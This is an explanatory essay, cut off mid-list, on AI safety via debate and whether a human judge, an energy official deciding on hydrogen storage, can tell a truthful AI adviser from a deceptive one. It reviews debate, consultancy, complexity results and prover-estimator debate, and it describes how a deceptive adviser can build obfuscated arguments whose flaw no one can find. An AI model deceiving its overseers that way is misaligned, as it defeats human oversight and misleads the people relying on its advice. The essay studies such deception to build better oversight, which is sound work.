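# Can a human judge tell a truthful AI adviser from a deceptive one when neither argument can be checked?

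## A judge, two advisers and arguments the judge cannot check

People ask AI systems for advice on matters they cannot settle themselves, and as the systems improve, the share of answers that an ordinary user can check will probably shrink. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising a system at a task that people can neither perform nor grade without help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two systems should argue against each other in front of a human judge. The philosopher Goldman (2001) had already asked a similar question in *Experts*, which was how a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts. The problem is hardest when one adviser is lying, both argue well, and the judge cannot follow either argument.

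An official in an energy ministry, a lawyer by training, has until Friday to approve or refuse a plan to store hydrogen in a disused salt cavern near a town. Two AI advisers have studied the plan. One tells her to approve it because the cavern will not leak for thirty years. The other tells her to refuse because the salt will slowly flow under the changing pressure and the roof will crack within ten years. Each gives her two hundred pages of technical reasons and has a reply to everything the other has written.

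Exactly one of the two answers is right. The official is the judge. The truthful adviser argues for the answer it believes correct, and the deceptive adviser knowingly argues for a wrong one. "Believes" can mean simply that the system would give that answer if nobody had instructed or rewarded it to give another.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one of the answers. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser and may question it. In the standard design, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

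The official is judging a debate. If the ministry had bought only one adviser, she would be judging a consultancy, and nobody would tell her what the adviser had left out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of a common way of training AI systems, in which people rate answers and the system learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the system learns to give answers that sound right. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opposing adviser adds.

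Both procedures reward persuasiveness, which is how likely an adviser is to win the judge's verdict, whether or not it is right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured it by the judge's approval, without using the correct answers. An adviser can become more persuasive without being more correct. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to include, for instance, needless jargon or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, averaged over debates in which it accused the real culprit and those in which it accused an innocent suspect.

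The condition that both advisers argue well is important. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as a lone consultant, human judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The model lied so clumsily that judges could tell, and the official cannot assume that a deceptive adviser will be as clumsy.

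### Three ways of failing to follow an argument

"She cannot follow the argument" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

The official may be unable to check the arguments because she has not seen the evidence. Suppose the advisers have read a sonar survey of the cavern and she has not, although she could understand its map and measurements if shown. This is an information gap. A debater can narrow it by quoting the evidence, provided that somebody guarantees the quotation. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a tossed coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Similarly, if the survey is confidential and neither adviser may quote from it, the official has two assertions about its contents and no way to check either.

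The argument may also be too long to check. Suppose the case for refusal rests on a simulation of thirty years of filling and emptying, in forty thousand steps of simple arithmetic. The official could check any one step, but she could not check them all by Friday, or even a week later. Irving and colleagues allowed for material of this size (one of their examples is an image of ten billion pixels) by letting the debaters show the judge small pieces of it. This works if the mistake is in one step and the opponent can point to it. The length is then only an information gap, because the official will understand the relevant line once she sees it. But sometimes the fault lies in how thousands of steps fit together. Showing her more pages does not help then, because every excerpt looks sound and no human can keep the whole argument in mind.

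The remaining possibility is that she cannot understand the concepts. Suppose the dispute depends on an equation for the flow of rock salt under varying loads, written in mathematics she never learned. Even with every document and a free month, she could not say which adviser has applied it properly. This is an ability gap, meaning that the judge could not follow the advisers' reasoning even with all the evidence. Goldman similarly distinguishes statements that a novice understands but cannot assess from statements that she does not understand at all. For the official, the survey's figures are the first kind and the flow equation is the second.

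Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, tested judges who lacked information that the debaters had. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and the judge had to answer a reading-comprehension question about it without having read it. Software marked which quotations were word for word. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, the judge saw about 3.5% of the story on average. Any judge given the whole story and enough time could probably have answered the question alone. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open what happens when the debaters reason or persuade better than the judge. Irving raised the same doubt in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. He said the debaters' advantage in those tests was knowledge, but that it may be something else in a task that requires reasoning.

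Later work has tried to do without the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no private document. They relied instead on the general advantage of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, over laypeople judging claims about unfamiliar science, such as whether a European fusion reactor had set a record for sustained energy. They regard this as a broader gap in capability, which is partly right, since the model presumably also argues better than its judges. But by the definitions used here it is still mainly an information gap, because they chose questions that are simple in structure, and a participant with a reliable encyclopedia could have settled most of them in a minute.

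*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to a gap in ability. The judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, but it is a weaker AI model, so it is uncertain whether the results carry over to people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which also uses a weaker model as judge, warns that its judge and the system under training share similar architectures and training data, and that a gap between humans and superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failure.

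### The right answer and the honest adviser

The official has to pick an answer. In the case as set up, the truthful adviser has the right answer, so picking the right answer and finding the honest adviser amount to the same task.

Identifying the honest adviser doesn't guarantee the right decision, because a truthful adviser can be mistaken. If the adviser who recommends approval sincerely believes the cavern is sound but has misjudged the salt, an official who correctly identifies it as honest and therefore follows its advice will approve a cavern that will crack. She might also reach the right answer without judging anyone's honesty, because she remembers that a similar cavern leaked. Two advisers can also disagree when neither is lying. There is then no liar to find, but there is still a right answer about the cavern.

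In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people were better at noticing that an AI adviser was often wrong than at telling whether it was deceiving them. Students discussed five reasoning questions, one after another, with a single adviser and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For some students, the researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions. These students later rated it as often incorrect (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 among students whose adviser had been right all four times). But when asked why it had been wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9.

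Each question had only two options, so an adviser that was only guessing would have got all four wrong just one time in sixteen. The record was therefore a hint of intent, and the students seem to have made little of it. This is partly defensible, because a badly misinformed adviser may leave the same record as a lying one.

What would count as doing well at either task? Suppose the official ignores both reports and tosses a coin. If approval is right, the coin says "approve" half the time, and if refusal is right, it says "refuse" half the time, so she scores 50% however common sound plans are. The same holds if she uses the coin to pick the honest adviser when exactly one of the two is honest. (With four possible answers the coin would score 25%.)

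A judge who follows a fixed habit can score well without learning anything from the advisers. If nine plans in ten are sound, an official who approves every plan is right 90% of the time. Experimenters guard against this by having a single consultant argue for the right and wrong answers equally often, or by randomly choosing which of two debaters gets the right answer. Even then, 50% is not always the fairest baseline. Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only the question and the two answers, with no story and no advisers, were right 60% of the time, presumably because the wording hinted at the right answer. Judges who scored 60% with advice would therefore have done no better than people without it.

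### What an observation is worth

To beat the coin, the official needs to observe something that truthful and deceptive advisers do not produce equally often. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how probable an observation is if the adviser is truthful, divided by how probable it is if the adviser is deceptive. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

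The judge starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the adviser recommending approval is truthful. Its report is fluent. Suppose nine in ten truthful advisers write fluent reports, and so do nine in ten deceptive ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The fluency may impress her, but it isn't evidence that the adviser is honest.

Now suppose 60% of truthful advisers and 20% of deceptive ones show a certain sign, and the judge sees it in this adviser. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, and her probability that this adviser is truthful rises to 75%. Counting advisers gives the same result. Among a hundred of each type, sixty truthful and twenty deceptive ones show the sign, and sixty out of eighty is 75%.

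A second adviser can help the judge, but only when one adviser shows the sign and the other does not. Suppose she knows that exactly one is truthful, and that whether one shows the sign has no influence on whether the other does. If only the first shows it, the ratio is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.4) = 6, which raises her confidence that the first is truthful from 50% to about 86%. If both show it, the ratio is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 1, and she is back at even odds. This is a serious limitation, because a deceptive adviser that knows what she is looking for will try to show the sign, and each success moves the ratio towards 1.

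The judge's own sense of being convinced is also an observation with a likelihood ratio. The experiment by Jones and colleagues allows a rough estimate of it. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer, and it convinced the student 76% of the time when its answer was true and 82% of the time when it was false. The likelihood ratio for the answer's being true is therefore 0.76 / 0.82, or about 0.93, which would lower a 50% probability to 48%. The difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant, so the real ratio may well be 1 or somewhat above it. Being convinced was thus almost no evidence that the answer was true, at least on these questions, which were the ones the students had been least sure about, and with no opponent to answer the adviser.

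### Where the views part

There are four competing views on whether the official can do better than this. The first is that the honest adviser wins when the advisers attack each other, because a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The second is that a deceptive adviser can prevent exposure with an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion containing an error that even an equally able opponent cannot find. The third, from a more sceptical tradition that includes Goldman, is that she should spend less effort on the arguments and more on indirect evidence, meaning evidence about the advisers themselves, such as their records, their interests and their standing with others. The fourth is that she can decide well without ever learning which adviser is honest.

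The disagreement is about four questions. How often do human judges do better than chance after hearing both sides? Does being correct make an adviser more persuasive, or does only skill matter? Does the order in which a judge considers the two cases change her verdict (an order effect)? Do findings from advisers about as able as the judge still hold when the advisers are far more able than she is?

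## The view that truth wins when advisers attack each other

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false conclusion must rest on at least one false statement or bad inference, so the deceptive adviser has to defend its whole case, while its opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge. The opponent has a reason to look for it, because it wins only if the other adviser loses. One exposed flaw is meant to be enough to decide the debate, however good the rest of the case looks, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

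If this is right, the official needs to understand only the point on which the dispute ends, rather than all two hundred pages on rock salt. Irving and colleagues compare her to a beginner at the board game Go, who cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good but can count the score after two copies of the program have played the game out. In their everyday example, two advisers debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have chosen Alaska. The debate should therefore end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and an adviser who switches to a new proposal partway through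 loses.

In the original proposal, nobody orders an adviser to lie. Both advisers may give the same answer, and the hope is that systems trained to win such debates will learn that honesty wins. One of the official's advisers has already chosen to deceive her, but if an honest adviser beats any liar, that would help her just as much, because she can side with the winner.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

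Suppose the decision depends on how much gas a pilot cavern lost over 1,024 days. The truthful adviser says the total is 51,200 kilograms, and the deceptive adviser says it is 50,200. The official has no time to add up the log's daily entries, but she can look up any one of them, and neither adviser can tamper with them.

Each adviser must now state a total for the first 512 days and another for the last 512. The truthful adviser gives 25,000 and 26,200. The deceptive adviser loses at once if it contradicts itself, so its two figures must add up to 50,200, and at least one must be false. It gives 25,000 and 25,200. The advisers agree about the first half, so they drop it and split the second half the same way. Whenever they differ on both halves, they follow either one.

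| Round | Days still in dispute | Truthful adviser's total | Deceptive adviser's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 26,200 | 25,200 |
| 2 | 256 | 13,100 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,500 | 6,250 |
| 4 | 64 | 3,300 | 3,050 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,620 | 1,490 |
| 6 | 16 | 800 | 670 |
| 7 | 8 | 410 | 350 |
| 8 | 4 | 204 | 144 |
| 9 | 2 | 103 | 73 |
| 10 | 1 | 52 | 22 |

After ten rounds, the advisers disagree about only one day. The official opens the log at that day and reads 52. She has looked up one number and checked two small additions per round. A column of a million entries would need only twenty rounds, because each round halves the number of entries still in dispute.

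The deceptive adviser cannot avoid detection by hiding the error better. If it spreads the missing 1,000 kilograms over all the days, its figure for almost every day is wrong by about one kilogram, and the opponent can direct the official to one of those days. The deceptive adviser could also dispute one of the truthful adviser's correct subtotals, but then all the truthful adviser's later figures are correct too, and the official can confirm the last of them in the log.

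Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting the prime numbers below some very large number, where the judge ends by testing whether a single number is prime. They apply the same halving to simulations. Each adviser states the system's condition at the midpoint and the end, and the advisers narrow their dispute to one step. The forty-thousand-step simulation of the official's cavern would take sixteen rounds. This works only if the simulation involves no randomness. Otherwise, a deceptive adviser can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

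### What the complexity result proves

The column of numbers is one case of a general theorem. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A check counts as quick if its time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, a judge who can only make quick checks can answer the questions in the class P. If one adviser can give her a proposed solution to check, she can also answer the questions in the class NP, which includes puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to verify.

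The judge can settle still harder questions when a second adviser argues against the first. With one statement from each side, she can settle questions of the form "is there a proposal that survives every objection?", and with a third statement she can ask whether the objection itself survives every reply. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, but no faster than a fixed power of it, she can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the work would take longer than the age of the universe. PSPACE includes the question of which side wins a game of Go with a capped number of moves if both play perfectly. The proof takes two lines, because mathematicians already knew how to turn any PSPACE question into a game that the side with the right answer can always win.

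The theorem uses these assumptions:

- The judge never makes a mistake. She is slow, but whatever she checks, she checks correctly.
- The designer picks the judge to suit the problem. The theorem guarantees that some quick checking procedure exists for each problem, and it is a further step to suppose that a lawyer in a ministry carries out that procedure.
- The advisers have unlimited computing power.
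- They play optimally. (Strictly, only the adviser with the right answer has to, since its winning strategy works against any opponent.)
- One adviser's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to collude.
- The question has a definite yes-or-no answer, and the judge sees everything that she needs for her final check.

For the theorem to apply in practice, training has to find something close to optimal play, and Irving and colleagues worried that it might cycle instead. Two systems could learn to be honest and, for lack of practice, lose the ability to expose lies. If one then started lying again, it would win. The advisers should also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar may win with lies that its opponent cannot refute. Training two copies of one system would ensure this, but a ministry that buys its advisers from two different companies has no such guarantee. Irving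 and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect any practical system to reach all of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, keep the same idealised advisers and ask how little the judge needs to read. In their scheme, one adviser writes out the whole calculation, the other names a single step as wrong, and the judge checks that step against its inputs. For the gas log, one adviser writes out all 1,023 additions and the official checks one. They estimate that the judge needs to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, whatever the difficulty of the problem. That estimate is a little low. Their formula gives the logarithm of the size of the calculation, plus three, so a calculation with a trillion steps would need about 43 bits, which is still very little reading. They list as an open problem whether debates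 between real language models behave this way.

Unlimited computing power is probably the least realistic assumption. In the gas log, the truthful adviser always knew which half was false. Suppose instead that it could not add up the column either, and that the deceptive adviser had falsified a single day. The truthful adviser would then have to guess at every split, and would reach the false entry one time in 1,024. Deceptive advisers can exploit this with obfuscated arguments. Irving co-wrote *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which calls the 2018 assumption too strong.

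The latest attempt to do without it is a set of rules proposed by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose an adviser defends a statistical method by claiming that two thirds of the published papers on it are sound and support it, where a bare majority would be enough. If the method lacks a majority, the adviser has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random among the papers listed as supportive therefore has at least a one in four chance of hitting a false claim, without knowing where the false claims are. Repeating the debate can bring that chance as close to certainty as desired. If the adviser claims only 50 papers out of 99, one false claim could overturn the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The rules let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Each adviser then does best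 by being honest, whatever the other does, but only on questions where the right answer has a sturdy argument behind it. The gas log does not qualify, because one false entry makes the total false.

### The image experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing single pixels to reveal to the judge, four or six in all, and could not misreport them. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels.

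The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and it chose the honest program 88.9% of the time when the six pixels came from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These comparisons make debate look somewhat better than it was, because the judge had to choose among ten digits when given random pixels but only between the two digits the programs had named in the debates. Another rule made the test harder for debate. Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted a loss if any of them fooled the judge. They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This version is closer to a like-for-like comparison, and its gain over random pixels is only 11 to 15 percentage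 points. Much of the honest side's advantage therefore came from forcing the liar to commit to one digit.

The experiment shows that an honest player can have the advantage in a game of this kind, but it is weak evidence about the official. The programs chose each move by testing thousands of continuations on the judge itself, which nobody can do with a person. The judge could also already recognize digits, so it lacked only information.

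### Concepts that the judge lacks

Irving and colleagues recognized that the ability gap was a harder problem, because sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. They thought debate could still work if the judge can apply the concepts mechanically. In their example, two advisers dispute a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but one denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this denial contradicts what both advisers have accepted.

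Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they admitted that much human reasoning uses concepts nobody can formalise in this way. If the official's dispute narrows to whether the equation for the flow of salt still holds when the pressure changes quickly, she cannot look up the answer in any log.

Even a judge who understands every word may refuse to believe a true statement that contradicts what she already thinks. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, training them, or identifying the kinds of question on which people judge badly. They considered it an empirical question whether people are good enough judges, and later researchers have tested it.

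### When a perfect reasoner still gets it wrong

A judge can also fail because time runs out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a deliberately simple model in which the world is a list of facts. The advisers take turns revealing one fact each, for a fixed number of rounds. They never lie about a fact, since the judge could check it and punish them, but they choose which facts to reveal. The judge updates her probabilities flawlessly, except that she treats the facts as if nobody had selected them.

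Suppose the cavern is safe only if all twenty of its valves are sound. All twenty are, but the official starts out thinking each valve is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If the debate lasts twenty rounds, the truthful adviser shows her one valve per round, and she ends up certain of the right answer. In general, the truthful adviser wins in this model whenever the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because either adviser can then reveal all of them alone.

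If the debate lasts only ten rounds, the truthful adviser can show the official ten valves, while the deceptive adviser spends its turns on the scenery. She gives each of the ten unseen valves an even chance of being sound, so she puts the probability that all twenty are sound at 1 in 1,024 and rejects a safe plan. The truthful adviser would need twenty rounds to prove that every valve is sound, but only one to prove that a valve is faulty.

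Kovařík and Carey describe two more ways debate can fail. First, if the question is whether the number of faulty valves is odd or even, the judge gives each answer a 50% chance until she has seen the last valve. Second, a deceptive adviser can stall by raising an alarming but harmless point that takes one turn to make and several to answer.

Truth does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by its own likelihood ratio, both sides present their strongest facts first, and the only error in the verdict comes from evidence that neither side has mentioned by the end. For debates in general, Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if its outcome depends heavily on which adviser speaks last.

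I think most readers of both papers would conclude that this damages the 2018 proposal less than it seems to, because the model leaves out binding claims, which the halving method depends on. Checking ten readings out of 1,024 reveals little about the total, but ten rounds are enough to settle the gas log because each adviser has to state subtotals and stand by them. Kovařík and Carey make this point themselves and consider such claims critical to the success of debate. In the valve example, a sensible official would likewise ask the deceptive adviser which valve is faulty. It would have to name one, which she could then inspect.

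### Paying an adviser to concede

Under the usual scoring, one adviser wins and the other loses, so a deceptive adviser that is already losing risks nothing by trying another falsehood. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes scoring each turn instead. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement seems to defeat the one before it. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the other adviser loses 2. An adviser that concedes gets 0 for that turn. The points accumulate, and the debate may stop at random after any turn.

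Demski assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that people can understand. An adviser that has just lost an exchange might still be able to earn 1 point with a convincing falsehood, with a 10% chance that the debate ends before the opponent can reply. If the penalty for being caught were 1 point, the adviser would lose 0.9 points on average and still gain 0.1 overall, which is better than conceding and earning nothing. With a penalty of 2 points, lying loses 0.8 points overall on average, so conceding is better. Earlier lies don't change this calculation, so an adviser that has lied once has no reason to keep lying.

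Demski also doubts how far the PSPACE result applies to people. The result needs a judge who accepts a claim about a huge calculation until somebody disputes it. The official did this when she accepted the total for the first 512 days because neither adviser challenged it. Accepting unchallenged claims is safe only if at least one adviser is honest. Demski instead assumes a judge who assesses each statement on its merits and sometimes gets it wrong. She might approve a delivery route because an adviser called it "peaceful", without checking its length. Later rounds are meant to correct such errors, and he claims only that debate would then reach NP.

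The scoring also has problems. In Demski's example, one adviser suggests spending a found $100 on a kitten. The other objects that the owner may have to move house and proposes doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Both score −1, so the adviser whose proposal was upheld did no better than the one whose objection failed. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, describes a worse case in the comments. The first adviser opens with a lie, and the second, expecting a convincing false reply to any true rebuttal, concedes to avoid losing 2 points. Demski accepts that honesty is safe only if such false replies succeed less than half the time, which he calls a high bar. He has since added that he offers little argument for preferring his scoring to the ordinary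 kind.

Shah thinks ordinary scoring already favours honesty, provided that true arguments reach a statement with no convincing reply before the debate ends. Demski answers that a liar can ignore the true argument. It can insist that two and two make five because two and three make six, and demand that its opponent find the mistake. The rules therefore have to make each adviser respond to the other's claims, as the halving method does. Shah and Demski agree that in the worst case, where every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only winning strategy. Demski still hopes that true rebuttals will be easier to find than false ones.

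## The view that a false argument can be made impossible to expose

An honest adviser can rebut a false argument only if it can find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe debates between people in which the honest debater knew the opponent's argument was wrong but could not find the error. Christiano had co-written the 2018 proposal, and he and Barnes were trying to make it work. They fixed several smaller weaknesses before they reached this one, which they could not fix.

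### Tests with human debaters

The questions were physics puzzles chosen to be hard for the judges. This put the judges close to the official's position, since they could read the whole question and still not settle it. The first judges, hired through an online service, gave poor verdicts, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

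A deceptive debater could do well by avoiding precise answers and steering the debate away from the weak part of its case. Barnes and Christiano therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters state their claims and object to each other's, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses the next subject, because otherwise a losing liar could keep returning to the same question.

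The rounds left room for misleading framing. Suppose the deceptive adviser tells the official that no cavern in this salt formation has ever leaked. This is true, but the only other cavern there opened last spring. The honest adviser cannot dispute the claim itself. Barnes and Christiano added to every round the question of which answer looks better given everything said in that round. The honest adviser can choose to argue about that question and explain what is misleading.

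Ambiguity was harder to handle. A debater might call the cavern "stable" and decide only later whether it meant that the walls will not move or that the roof will not fall. The remedy was cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent may question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has since turned to, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If a liar settles every detail of its case in advance, the honest debater can go straight to the flaw. If the liar leaves details open, the copy's answers will conflict with the liar's later ones, and the honest debater can quote both to the judge.

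Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the human tests a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the questions. This gave each team a reason to write clear notes. Cross-examination also extends the 2018 theoretical result from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, if the advisers have unlimited computing power. In NEXP, the argument for the right answer may be exponentially long, provided a person can understand each step.

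Claims about probabilities needed a different scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a valve a 98% chance of lasting the winter, and the liar gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewards the debater whose forecast was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how much evidence the outcome provides for one forecast over the other. With a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases and loses 5.3 points in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

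### An error that neither side can find

None of these rules helps if the honest debater does not know where the error is. Suppose the deceptive adviser wants to defend the false claim that the cavern's roof will hold for thirty years. It picks a fact that neither adviser can establish, such as whether there is a seam of clay above the roof, and makes two claims:

- There is no clay seam above the roof.
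- If there is no clay seam above the roof, the roof will hold.

If both claims were true, the roof would hold. It will not hold, so exactly one of them is false. The first is false if there is a seam, and the second is false if there is not. (Logicians count the second claim as false only if there is no seam and the roof still fails.) The truthful adviser may be certain that the roof will crack, because it has learned from the records of hundreds of caverns. But it knows nothing about the clay, so it can only give each claim a 50% chance of being false.

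The deceptive adviser can now defend each claim with two more, built in the same way. This gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Neither adviser knows which half is wrong at each split, whereas the truthful adviser in the gas log example always knew.

Barnes and Christiano also give a method for constructing such arguments in ordinary language. The liar chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then does the same for the subclaim. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has made so many false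 assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, somebody could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easier way to find the flaw in each than to examine every claim. The debates show that people can build obfuscated arguments in physics, but not how often a careful judge would accept one. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often such arguments won, and a reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

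### Checking 20 steps out of 1,000

Suppose the case for approval has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and the official has time to check 20. If one step is false and she picks her 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it.

Most likely, all 20 steps pass. This is certain if the argument is sound and has a 98% chance of happening if one step is false, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the adviser is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. If she began 50% confident that the argument is sound, she is now 50.5% confident. To reach 75%, she would have to check 667 steps without finding a mistake, and to reach 95%, 948 steps.

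Li and colleagues prove that, however the steps to check are chosen, an argument in which every step must hold can have a false step placed where 20 checks change the chance of acceptance by at most two percentage points. This is true even if an honest adviser helps to choose the steps, provided that the adviser's own checks count towards the 20 and that the only way to learn about a step is to check it.

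The calculation also assumes that the official never misjudges a step. If she wrongly rejected one sound step in a hundred, a sound argument of 1,000 steps would give her about ten apparent errors, and the false one would give her about eleven. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they wrote out part of an honest argument for one of their puzzles. The largest disagreement at any end point was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

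### When true arguments are long too

Distrusting any argument this long would not help the official if truthful advisers needed long arguments as often as liars did on a question like hers. Length would then be no better a sign of deception than fluency. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison. One had reached about 30 claims when less than half of it had been expanded, and a mistake in any one of many of those claims could have undermined the whole argument.

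The judge also cannot tell whether an adviser is honest by asking if its argument matches the way it reached its belief. An honest expert may have used shortcuts learned from experience, but to convince a layperson it has to give a long chain of explicit steps that it never went through itself.

The deceptive adviser can use the same facts to attack a true argument. It says that the other side's 1,000 steps must contain a mistake, but that it cannot say where. The truthful adviser would say the same about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, the official hears one adviser say that an error is unlikely and the other say that an error is likely, and almost every step she checks is correct.

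Sometimes the honest adviser can break this symmetry. Suppose the dispute is about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. The liar divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest adviser cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano, who introduced an example of this kind, doubt that the lie would succeed. The honest adviser could explain that checking the test is much easier than searching the ranges. Failing to find a mistake in the test is therefore evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find a factor in the ranges is only very weak evidence that none exists.

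In the physics debates, the honest side often had no such explanation. A reader suggested that the honest side should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. According to a reply below the post, an expert may be suspicious only because they have solved many such problems and this approach feels messy. That may be a good reason, but the judge cannot assess it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another way to expose the liar, by asking it a test question. The honest adviser multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the liar whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The honest adviser knows the answer, so if the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, the judge can see that the liar lacks the ability it claims.

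This requires test questions that the liar cannot tell from real ones, and for some problems nobody can produce them. The counterexample is the puzzle of finding an input that gives a required output from a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles any text unpredictably. Preparing such a puzzle with a known answer is as hard as solving one. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that this would count against the liar only if the test question were as hard as the real one, and that nobody yet knew how to define that similarity precisely.

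Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a claim only if its argument is either short enough to search for flaws or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. In complexity theory terms, debate between efficient advisers lets the judge solve at most the problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. An expert can often be rightly 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify.

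### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Irving published in 2025 with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. They propose that the honest side should only have to state how likely each claim is to be wrong, without finding the error. The other side then has to show that these probabilities are mistaken.

One adviser is the prover and the other is the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

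1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover breaks its case into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
5. The advisers repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the small claim that remains.

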